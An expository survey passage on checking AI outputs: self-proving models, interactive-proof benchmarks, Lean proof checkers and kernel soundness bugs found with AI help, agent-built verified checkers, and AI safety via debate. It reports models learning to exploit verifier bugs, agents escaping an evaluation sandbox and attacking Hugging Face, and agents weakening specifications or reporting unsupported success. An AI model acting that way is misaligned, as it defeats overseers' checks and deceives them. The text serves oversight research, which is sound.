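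Because this training rewards acceptance, it would also reinforce any trick that gets wrong answers accepted. The soundness bound limits the success rate of any such trick to at most s. However, the bound applies only to V as specified. If the program that implements V has a bug, training may teach the model to exploit it.

### Proving a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested their methods on the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The prover sends this answer with two whole numbers, 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that

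1 · 212 + (−1) · 159 = 53,

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. In general, for inputs a and b, the prover sends y, u and v, and the verifier checks that ua + vb = y and that y divides a and b.

The division test rules out answers that are too large, because no number above the GCD divides both inputs, and the equation rules out answers that are too small. For example, a prover might claim that the GCD of 212 and 159 is 1, which passes the division test. But both numbers are multiples of 53, so u · 212 + v · 159 is also a multiple of 53 and cannot equal 1. The soundness error is therefore zero, and the verifier needs no randomness. The verifier must also check that y is positive, a condition the paper leaves implicit. Without this check, −53 would pass with the coefficients −1 and 1.

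The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, trained from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The researchers then tested it on 1000 pairs that it had not seen in training:

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
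| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers from the model trained with plain transcript learning, although only 1.2% of all its answers were wrong. About 97% of the rejected answers were therefore correct, but the model had failed to find valid coefficients for them. Acceptance guarantees that an answer is correct, but rejection is only weak evidence that it is wrong.

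For the last row, the researchers added the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the GCD and the coefficients. The model writes out these steps before its proof, and a simple program removes them before the proof reaches the verifier. Many pairs need more steps than the models were shown, but the models proved more answers than they could have by carrying out those steps alone.

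Each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, while the reinforcement learning run took more than a month. It is unclear how much reinforcement learning helped, because the paper gives the model's starting verifiability as 60.3% in a table, 40% in the text and 48% in a caption. The experiment tests whether a network can learn to prove its answers, using a task that doesn't need such proofs because ordinary software computes a GCD almost instantly.

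### Proving that two networks differ

The GCD proof is a single message. The protocol with shuffled copies checks graph non-isomorphism, a claim about two networks, and nobody knows a short written proof of this claim that works for every case.

One example pair has ten points in each network. The first, a prism, consists of two rings of five points, with each point joined to its counterpart in the other ring. The second, a Möbius ladder, is a single ring of ten points, with each point joined to the one opposite. In both networks every point has three neighbours. In the version used by Shu and colleagues, the protocol runs as follows:

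1. The verifier tosses a fair coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles the names of its points and sends the result to the prover. It prepares 24 such challenges, with a new coin toss and a new shuffle for each.
2. The prover states which network each challenge came from.
3. The verifier accepts if all 24 answers are right.

An honest prover can tell the two graphs apart by a property that shuffling preserves, such as whether the points can be coloured red and blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. The Möbius ladder can be coloured this way because the colours alternate around the ring and opposite points, which are five steps apart, get different colours, but the prism cannot because colours cannot alternate around a ring of five. The prover can therefore answer every challenge correctly, so the completeness error is zero.

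If the claim is false, the shuffled copies reveal nothing about the coin tosses, so the prover guesses each one correctly with probability one half. Because the 24 tosses are independent, the soundness error is 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million, even if the prover receives all the challenges before answering any.

The verifier must keep its coin tosses secret until the prover answers. Woodcock and colleagues call this a private-coin proof, unlike a public-coin proof, in which the verifier reveals its random choices. Sumcheck works with public coins because the prover commits to a polynomial before it learns the next draw. In the graph protocol, the prover has to work out the coin toss, so a prover that saw the tosses could convince the verifier of any false claim.

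The completeness error is zero only if the prover can always tell the networks apart. A model that identifies each challenge with 95% accuracy, independently of the others, gets all 24 right only 29% of the time.

### How well language models follow such protocols

Shu and colleagues included seven pairs of networks in Merlin-Bench, their benchmark of 100 true claims from 15 families of problems. The name refers to Merlin and Arthur, the traditional names for the prover and the verifier. For 36 of the claims, the model sends one certificate, as in the GCD example. Another 40 require several messages and use six protocols, including graph non-isomorphism and sumcheck. The remaining 24 use existing checkers, including Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

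The model has ten minutes and one attempt per case, and it can write and run code. All six multi-message protocols have a soundness error below 2⁻²³. Five have a completeness error of zero and the sixth has one below 10⁻¹⁰, so the verifier's random choices explain almost none of the failures.

Shu and colleagues tested ten models. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra three times each, so the scores below for those two are means with standard deviations. The other rows are counts from a single run.

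| Model | One message (36) | Several messages (40) | Existing checkers (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0 ± 1.0 | 21.0 ± 2.6 | 16.0 ± 2.0 | 62.0 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 9.3 ± 0.6 | 12.3 ± 3.1 | 41.3 ± 2.9 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Given this spread, the gap between Sol and Claude 5 Opus may be due to chance. The scores also depend on case selection, because Shu and colleagues kept a case only if Sol could complete it when given a reference solution and at least one less capable model failed it without one. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would succeed with protocols in general.

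To find out why models fail, the researchers examined one run each of Sol and Terra on the 40 multi-message cases. Sol failed 16 cases, and in 7 of them (44%) it mishandled the protocol or its tools, for example by sending a malformed message or losing track of the exchange. Terra failed 31 and made such errors in 18 (58%). These errors were not always the only reason for failure, because in some cases the model also lacked an adequate method. In a separate count, Sol had essentially the right method in 8 of its failures and Terra in 7.

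Terra solved 9 of the 40 cases without advice. With practical tips, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time to submit, it solved 14. General mathematical hints led it to a sound method more often, but it still solved only 9. It solved 22 when the prompt explained how the particular case was built and outlined a strategy.

The hardest pairs of networks show why such specific advice matters. Shu and colleagues build both networks in each pair from small gadgets joined by straight or crossed connections. They differ structurally only in whether the number of crossed connections is even or odd. Renaming points can change which connections look crossed, so the prover has to recover the gadgets and work out the parity for the whole network, which in some cases has 10,800 points.

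Practice on other protocols may also help. In another test with 48 cases for existing checkers, Terra solved 51% after reading a study guide that Sol had written from its attempts at the other two groups, compared with 36% after reading a guide written without any such attempts.

### An exact verifier for every task

These guarantees require someone to write an exact verifier for each task in advance and prove it sound. Amit and colleagues also train a separate model for each task, although they suggest that one model could learn to satisfy several verifiers. The theorem IP = PSPACE ensures that verifiers exist for a vast range of problems, but only for problems with a precise definition of a correct answer. Amit and colleagues extend their definitions to questions with several acceptable answers and to approximately correct answers, but someone still has to define exactly how far an answer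 may be from the truth.

A language model could serve as the verifier for questions without such a definition, but *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that completeness and soundness do not then hold automatically. Near the limit of its competence, a model may reject good arguments and miss flaws in bad ones. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts self-proving models, which have hand-crafted verifiers, with systems that train the verifier too. Training the verifier can change which wrong answers it accepts, so a soundness proof for the original verifier no longer applies.

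## Lean proofs written by AI

Self-proving models need a new exact verifier for each kind of question. In mathematics, a single program, called a proof assistant, can check proofs of almost any claim that people can state precisely. Most AI developers who work on formal proofs use a proof assistant called Lean. Its main library, Mathlib, contains more than 250,000 theorems, according to *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026).

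### A large search and a small kernel

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. A computer can check that an object is a proof of a given statement as mechanically as it can check that 5 is a whole number. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) introduces the idea with the theorem that if a real number ρ is less than 1, then 0 < 1 − ρ. To prove it, a user can type the single word "linarith", which runs a tactic, a program that searches for proofs about linear inequalities. When the search succeeds, the tactic writes out the complete proof object, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

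A Lean tactic can be large and full of mistakes without making the result unsound, because Lean's kernel rejects any faulty proof object the tactic produces. The same applies to a language model that writes the whole file. The kernel checks only the proof object, so it makes no difference whether a student, a search program or a dishonest model wrote it. If the kernel is correct and the axioms are consistent, the soundness error is zero even against provers with unlimited computing power, and the kernel needs no randomness. The kernel doesn't have to find the proof, but unlike the verifiers in interactive proofs, it reads the whole proof, so its work grows with the proof's length.

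Failure to find a proof, by contrast, is only weak evidence that a claim is false. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) consider any system in which a model proposes proofs, a checker tests them, and the search stops after a number of attempts that a program can compute in advance. They prove that such a system fails to prove infinitely many provable statements, however good the model is. In practice, a model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, often because the argument relies on standard results that Mathlib lacks.

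### What remains trusted

A Lean file can compile without proving anything. The placeholder "sorry" stands in for any missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning. An author can also declare the desired result as an axiom, or prove a theorem that only resembles the intended one. Lean even lets a file run its own code while it compiles. For these reasons, a verifier that receives a proof from a stranger has to rely on more than the kernel:

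- **The kernel** must accept only valid proofs, and the software and hardware that run it must work correctly.
- **The permitted axioms** must be consistent. Checkers usually allow Lean's three standard ones: equivalent propositions are equal, related elements become equal in a quotient, and one can choose an element from any non-empty type.
- **The checking tool** must compare the submitted theorem with the intended one and find every axiom that the proof uses.
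- **The sandbox**, which confines the submission's code, must prevent it from tampering with the verdict.
- **The formal statement** must mean what people think it means.

The sandbox matters most when a capable model wrote the proof. Kang and Kim recount how, in July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model combined previously unknown vulnerabilities to escape an evaluation environment that OpenAI had tested. The agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

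### Cooperating and hostile authors

Lean proof checkers guard against different degrees of dishonesty by the author. AXLE, a cloud service from Axiom Math, has handled more than 500 million requests. Its verify_proof tool compares a submission with a separate file that states the theorem. It rejects missing proofs, extra axioms, altered statements and definitions that Lean marks as unsafe. However, it assumes that everything in the submission entered Lean through the normal route, where the kernel checks each item. Code that runs during compilation can bypass that route, and Xin and colleagues deliberately leave this possibility open to make the tool faster. On 1000 real requests, its median time was under a second. SafeVerify took about 10 times as long and Comparator 99 times as long.

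SafeVerify and Comparator are independent tools for checking hostile submissions. Both replay the whole proof through the kernel, so the result doesn't depend on what happened when the author compiled it. Comparator comes from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, every theorem that passes is guaranteed to have the intended statement, use only permitted axioms, and be accepted by the kernel. This guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the submission cannot escape the sandbox and that nobody runs the tool from a privileged account.

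Xin and colleagues expect few AI-generated proofs to need this protection. That may be right for a model that is only trying to prove a theorem, but they also offer verify_proof as a source of training rewards. A training run tests thousands of candidate proofs at a time and reinforces whatever passes, including a trick the model found by accident. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes such a case. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a search command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had this fault. The paper therefore recommends using the strictest available check during training. If a developer applies it only to the final answers, the model may already have learned to rely on the weaker check's mistakes.

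*FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had solved as of August 2026, assumes a hostile author. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, check its submissions as follows:

1. The model works in a container, an isolated software environment, without network access. It can run any command there and even alter its own copy of Lean, but only the text of its proof leaves the container.
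2. A second container, also without network access, holds a clean copy of Lean and the trusted statement. Comparator compiles the statement and the submission separately, in a sandbox that restricts where the submission's code can write.
3. Outside the sandbox, Comparator checks that the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on match the trusted version exactly. It also checks that the proof uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones.
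4. Comparator replays the entire submission through the kernel.

Five AI systems attempted the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. Adamczewski and Bloom list the Lean kernel, Comparator and its sandbox as the parts that must still be trusted. The formal statements must be trusted too. Volunteers had already written 50 of the 68 statements for an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. Software produced the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős problems, reviewed each one.

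*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), an earlier benchmark, compared the two strict checkers on the same submissions. It used 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them according to SafeVerify. Comparator rejected the submissions for five of these, which Adamczewski attributes to an unusual defect in the Lean versions of those conjectures. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources, so the score under Comparator was 144.

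The net change of three comes from seven disagreements, none of which Adamczewski attributes to cheating. Close agreement between the tools gives some reassurance about the parts in which they differ, such as the comparison of statements, but none about the Lean kernel, because both tools use it.

### Faults in the kernel

In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several faults that let the kernel accept a proof of "False", which no consistent system can prove. Everything follows from "False", so one such fault is enough to prove any statement, true or not.

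The first of these cases weakened the guarantee least. Patrick Hulin found the flaw with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). An attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had simpler ways to get an invalid proof past Lean. Comparator was not vulnerable.

A more serious fault emerged a week later. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no gaps that Lean could detect, but it relied on a missing check in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that this fault could also make Comparator accept a false proof. The Lean developers' account, which the forum user skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for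 Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describes the fault as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic. The developers published a fix an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the fault on 28 July.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more faults, which the company's internal models had found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) presents the fixes as the main news of the September release, but its *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) shows that users could already get them on 21 August. The table lists all five faults and what would have stopped a false proof in each case. It includes two alternative kernels, nanoda (written in Rust by Chris Bailey) and lean4lean.

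| Kind of fault | First corrected in | Found by | Effective protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check, exploitable only from within the kernel's process | 4.32.1 | Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| Missing type check | 4.32.2 | Kumar with AI assistance | Up-to-date nanoda |
| Faulty reuse of earlier results | 4.33.1 | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda |
| Missing validity check | 4.33.1 | OpenAI's internal models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
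| Memory corruption | 4.33.1 | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda |

The list is not complete. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) includes three further soundness faults, one of which affected users of Comparator.

These faults matter because a soundness guarantee must hold for every submitted proof, however cleverly constructed. The kernel is a fixed checker, so if it accepts even one false proof, its soundness error is 1 against a prover that knows that proof. OpenAI's three faults needed deliberately constructed input, so they posed little risk to mathematicians checking their own work. Such faults pose a greater risk to a benchmark or training run that accepts proofs from a strong model, because strong models can now find them.

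The faults also show that Lean's soundness depends on more than the logic of its small kernel. One of the three was in the software that manages Lean's memory. Lean also uses an outside library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and errors in older versions of it can lead Lean to wrong conclusions. The August release therefore requires a newer version of the library and limits how large a number the kernel will compute. It also makes the kernel check some intermediate results that it used to accept unchecked.

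A Lean proof has one advantage over a verdict from a person or a trained model, which is that anyone can keep the file and check it again. If a bug in the kernel let a false proof through, a new check may reject it once the developers have fixed the bug.

### What a second kernel adds

Comparator can run a second kernel, nanoda, in addition to Lean's own. Its documentation says the user then has to trust only that at least one of the two kernels is correct. A false proof would have to pass both, which is harder than passing either one.

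Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both wrongly accepted Kumar's proof. Each lacked a different check, and the proof exploited both gaps. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the fault in nanoda, and its developer had fixed it a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Once Lean's fix came out, up-to-date versions of both kernels would have rejected the proof, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it a few days earlier.

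A second kernel helps less when it shares a mistake with the first. The missing validity check in the table affected both Lean's kernel and nanoda, so the same false proof passed both. Kumar's fault affected lean4lean because its developers had carried over the relevant part from Lean's own kernel. The failures of two kernels are therefore not independent, and multiplying their error rates does not give the rate at which both fail.

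Using more kernels reduces the risk of a shared mistake but does not remove it. The Lean Kernel Arena compares more than a dozen checkers on a common set of tests, although some of them are variants of one another. Reservoir's *lean eval* describes a benchmark that already requires proofs to pass both Comparator and nanoda. By contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom list only the Lean kernel in the trusted base for *FrontierMath Erdős*.

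### Checkers for the answers of untrusted solvers

Separating finding from checking also works for solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. Engineers use them to show, for example, that no attack on a system exists within stated limits. Anyone can test a solution that a solver finds, but a report that no solution exists leaves nothing to inspect unless the solver also provides a certificate, a record of steps that proves the answer.

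Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates certificates with four conditions on two statements x and y:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No assignment of true and false satisfies all four conditions. A certificate can show this in two steps. The first adds the condition "x" and notes that it follows from conditions 1 and 2: if x were false, condition 1 would make y true, and condition 2 would then fail. The second derives a contradiction from "x" and conditions 3 and 4, because condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 then fails. The notes specify which conditions to use and in which order, so the checker doesn't have to search and can be small enough for someone to prove it correct.

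In Philipp's project, AI agents write all the code and proofs, including the checkers. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but no person reviews the code or proofs. For each certificate format, the agents first write a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle and prove that a simple checker meets it. Other agents then write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust programs. Most formats therefore have two verified checkers. The agents that write them may be careless or may try to get a passing verdict without doing the work, but a proof assistant's kernel can check a proof about a checker without relying on whoever wrote the checker, just as it can for any other theorem.

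Verus relies on z3, an untrusted solver. Philipp extended z3 to produce certificates and used the new checkers on the answers Verus needed. The project certified all 3,726 queries from 20 software packages. For another kind of solver, two checkers accepted 15,662 proofs. The project also found soundness faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, which had reported that no solution existed when one did.

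Philipp's threat model includes agents that weaken a specification, hide an unproved assumption, or report a success that no check supports. Once reviewers approve a specification, the environment stops the implementing agents from changing it, and a separate agent reruns all the tests from a clean start. Every product comes with a long list of what remains trusted, including Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, part of Verus, the programs that read input files, and the human review of the specifications.

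In a test with deliberate attacks, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the working rules failed in six places, which Philipp then corrected. Those tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. The two checkers for a format are not fully independent, because the agents that write the fast version read the Isabelle specification first. Freezing the specification stops agents from changing it later, but it also preserves any mistake the reviewers missed.

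### When the formal statement is wrong

Mistakes of this kind are common in Lean benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss a problem about the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. According to the original text, the general solution is x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. The Lean version makes the following claim for all whole numbers x, y and u, and for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

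if x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, then x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.

The translator left out the condition that u equals y − 2x. The Lean version also requires the formula to hold for every n, when each solution should correspond to some n. This version is easy to refute, because with x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0, the equation holds but the conclusion becomes 0 = 1. If a benchmark accepted disproofs, a model could score a point by supplying these four numbers. The kernel would correctly accept the disproof, but it wouldn't help determine the equation's solutions.

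The original text has a separate mistake, swapping u and x in the formula. Replacing y with u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the formula should begin with u + x√3. Correcting this alone would not fix the Lean version, because the same four numbers also refute the corrected formula.

A faulty statement can also be too easy to prove. An early version of a problem from the benchmark CombiBench had contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows, so the theorem had a trivial proof. Lean's conventions can also lead to faulty statements, because a formula may not have its usual meaning. Division by zero gives zero, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers.

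To measure how common such defects are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The tests produced 4,833 findings. Machine-checked certificates confirm 398 of them (399 in another part of the paper), for example by giving a counterexample or showing that a problem's assumptions cannot all hold. Most of the others are warnings about possible defects, such as division without a guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and some are false alarms. Several of the 13 versions are copies or adaptations of the same benchmark, so one defect may be counted more than once, and neither figure gives the share of faulty problems. The tests also cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended.

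Sometimes the informal claim is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another AI system's attempt at an Erdős problem that uses the word "density", which has several definitions. The system disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, and that part remains open under a third. Both results can be correct, but a kernel cannot determine which definition Erdős intended.

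Careful translation into Lean can also expose mistakes in published mathematics. Mejari and colleagues formalized a well-known textbook result about recovering random noise from a measured signal. To prove it in Lean, they had to justify exchanging the order of two infinite sums, a step the textbook doesn't justify. They found that under the book's assumptions the result holds with probability one, although the book's wording suggests that it holds in every case.

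### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Kang and Kim report that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that press reports counted 722 manuscripts in 372 families. Many of the manuscripts have Lean versions, but OpenAI says it has not formalized all the results and that some of the unformalized ones could have problems.

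The release shows that a model can write proposed proofs far faster than experts can referee them, but not how many of the proofs are correct. If a result has no Lean version, readers still need an expert to go through the argument, because they cannot judge whether it is right by how fluently it is written. If a result is formalized, they can run a strict checker with more than one kernel, and the expert only has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. That reading is especially important if the same system wrote both the proof and the formal statement.

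One of the boldest claims is that the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This would be a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. OpenAI's catalogue of formalizations includes Lean code for the claim but lists its review status as unchecked. OpenAI also lists the result as one of two that did not follow its standard production procedure.

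By 9 October, the number of manuscripts in OpenAI's own description had fallen to 719. The drop does not by itself show that anyone found three false proofs, since authors also withdraw or merge papers for other reasons. In September, OpenAI had also announced a Lean proof by AI about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mejari and colleagues note that it had not yet been independently reviewed when they wrote.

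## Debate between two models before a human judge

A proof assistant can check only precisely stated claims, and no protocol with a single prover works for every computation that consults human judgment. Adding a second prover that is rewarded for exposing the first prover's errors removes this limit. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models this way so that people could supervise work they cannot check unaided.

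### The debate game

Two models receive the same question. Each states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one model wins exactly when the other loses. The developer trains the models by having them play against each other, the method used to train the strongest Go programs. After training, a user can take a model's answer without holding a debate.

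In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one line of argument, not a full comparison of the two places. If both models always choose their best reply, that line is evidence about all the arguments the models left out.

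"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only a few pixels, and the competing models chose which ones to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Narrowing a disagreement

Debate can also settle questions whose full answer is too long for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is false. Bob points to a false count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

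| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | Her two halves | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5 and rules for Bob. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could not have won, because all her numbers would have been correct. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 rounds and still ends with the judge checking a single number.

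The same narrowing works for computations. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, Bob says which half of the run contains an error, and they repeat this until their disagreement is down to a single step, which the judge carries out. A run of 2ⁿ steps takes n rounds, if the memory is small enough to write down. Irving and colleagues conclude that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. If a single prover submits a solution and nobody replies, such a judge can decide only problems in NP, those with short solutions that are easy to check.

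Unlike sumcheck, this method doesn't need the computation to be in algebraic form. If the disputed step is a question for a person, the judge can ask that person.

Theorists studied competing provers long before anyone applied them to AI. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite *Making games short*, a 1997 paper by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian in which two provers with unlimited computing power try to convince a polynomial-time verifier. Feige and Kilian's protocols for PSPACE need fewer rounds than standard interactive proofs, but they rely on algebraic methods that fail when there is an oracle.

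### What has to be true of the debaters

In the example with primes, Bob has to know the true counts to tell which half to dispute. The original theorem therefore assumes that both debaters are equally able and have unlimited computing power. That is a strong assumption even for this example, because the best known way to count the primes below 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

The debaters must also have opposing goals. If Bob gains by letting a false claim pass, no disputed step reaches the judge. Developers often use two copies of the same model, so they depend on training or instructions to make the copies oppose each other.

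Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds. The assumption fails for obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater can produce quickly but an honest debater may need exponential time to refute.

Finally, the judge has to decide the last step correctly. If people consistently get a question wrong, a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

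### Debate about noisy human judgments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their version doubly-efficient debate. If the full computation takes T steps, the time an honest debater needs grows only slightly faster than T, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited time.

In the simplest case, people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks that step against the earlier steps it depends on. For a contract with 1000 passages, Alice marks every passage as correct, Bob names a bad one, and a person reads only that passage. The single-prover protocols for robust computations could miss that passage, but an honest Bob finds it.

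People don't always agree, however. The harder version of the protocol uses a stochastic oracle, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. Alice claims that the computation outputs 1, and the debate follows it one bit at a time:

1. Alice reports the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on. If the step is a question for people, this is the share of people who would say yes.
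2. Separate copies of Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number. The debaters add the two and drop the whole-number part.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's reported probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob may abort if he thinks the reported probability is wrong. The judge then puts this one question to many people and compares the share of yeses with Alice's report. If the difference is too large, Alice loses, and otherwise she wins.
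5. If Bob never aborts, the last bit of the computation decides the debate.

The shared coin toss in steps 2 and 3 stops Alice from choosing whichever answer suits her when people are divided. If three quarters of people would say a study has a serious flaw, the computation should treat it as flawed in three quarters of its runs. Adding the two debaters' numbers gives a uniformly random result as long as one debater draws its number honestly.

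Bob can only estimate the true probabilities by sampling, so he can't catch very small misreports. Alice could shade thousands of reports slightly, and the effects might add up. The theorem therefore needs a condition on the computation M. It is K-Lipschitz if replacing the human oracle O with any other oracle O′ changes the output probability by less than K times the largest change in any answer:

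|Pr[M = 1 with O] − Pr[M = 1 with O′]| < K · (largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

Suppose M is K-Lipschitz and gives the right output with probability above 2/3. Then if Alice is honest and her claim is true, she wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If her claim is false and Bob is honest, she wins with probability at most 2/5, whatever she does. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the completeness and soundness errors from at most 2/5 each to around 1%. The number of human judgments grows as K² but does not depend on T.

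The proof bounds the harm from shading. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and an honest Bob almost always aborts when a report is wrong by 3/(4d) or more. So if he never aborts, the debate has followed M with an oracle that differs from the real one by less than 1/d on each question. By the Lipschitz condition, the output probability changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

### Twenty million judgments

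The published protocol specifies how many human answers the judge collects after Bob aborts:

r = 192 · d² · log 100.

The logarithm is natural, as the probability bounds in the proof show. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million. The value of r is the same whether the computation has a thousand steps or a trillion, but the protocol saves human work only if the full computation would need more than 20 million judgments. The judge collects the r judgments only if Bob aborts, and only for the one disputed question.

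The sample is so large because the judge has to detect very small differences. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate is about a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study, and Bob disputes this. With K = 1, Alice wins only if the measured share is within 1/600 of her report, or between about 74.8% and 75.2%. A sharper standard inequality would reduce the sample to about 3.3 million for the same accuracy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean with different constants, and they advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt.

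The protocol requires even more of the honest debaters. For K = 1, the proof requires Alice's reports to be within 1/1200 of the true share, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a computation of a million steps, she reaches this accuracy by simulating about 80 million human answers for each step. A model that predicts human opinion with an error of one or two points would lose debates about true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the protocol could work with less accurate debaters.

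Many useful computations also have a much larger K. Suppose a contract passes only if a person approves each of its 1000 passages, and every passage is almost certain to be approved. Lowering each approval probability slightly lowers the chance that the whole contract passes by almost 1000 times as much, so K is about 1000. The judge would then need about 20 trillion answers to settle one disputed passage. If people's answers never varied, one answer would be enough. The theorem is most useful for computations whose results never change much when opinion shifts slightly on many questions at once.

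### How little of the debate a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to decide correctly. The debate itself may be very long, and both debaters have unlimited computing power.

The main tool is the same pointing strategy. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location Bob gives, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits.

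The saving is large when a computation checks whether the number of yeses among 1000 oracle answers is even. A verifier facing a single prover has to ask the oracle nearly every question again. In a debate, the computation can be done with 999 two-input gates, and the judge reads 13 bits, at most two of which are oracle answers.

For harder problems, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length. Alice then writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would have used to decide that debate, and Bob points to an error in it. The judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. This method covers every problem in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on n. No problem outside this class has a debate in which the judge reads so few bits.

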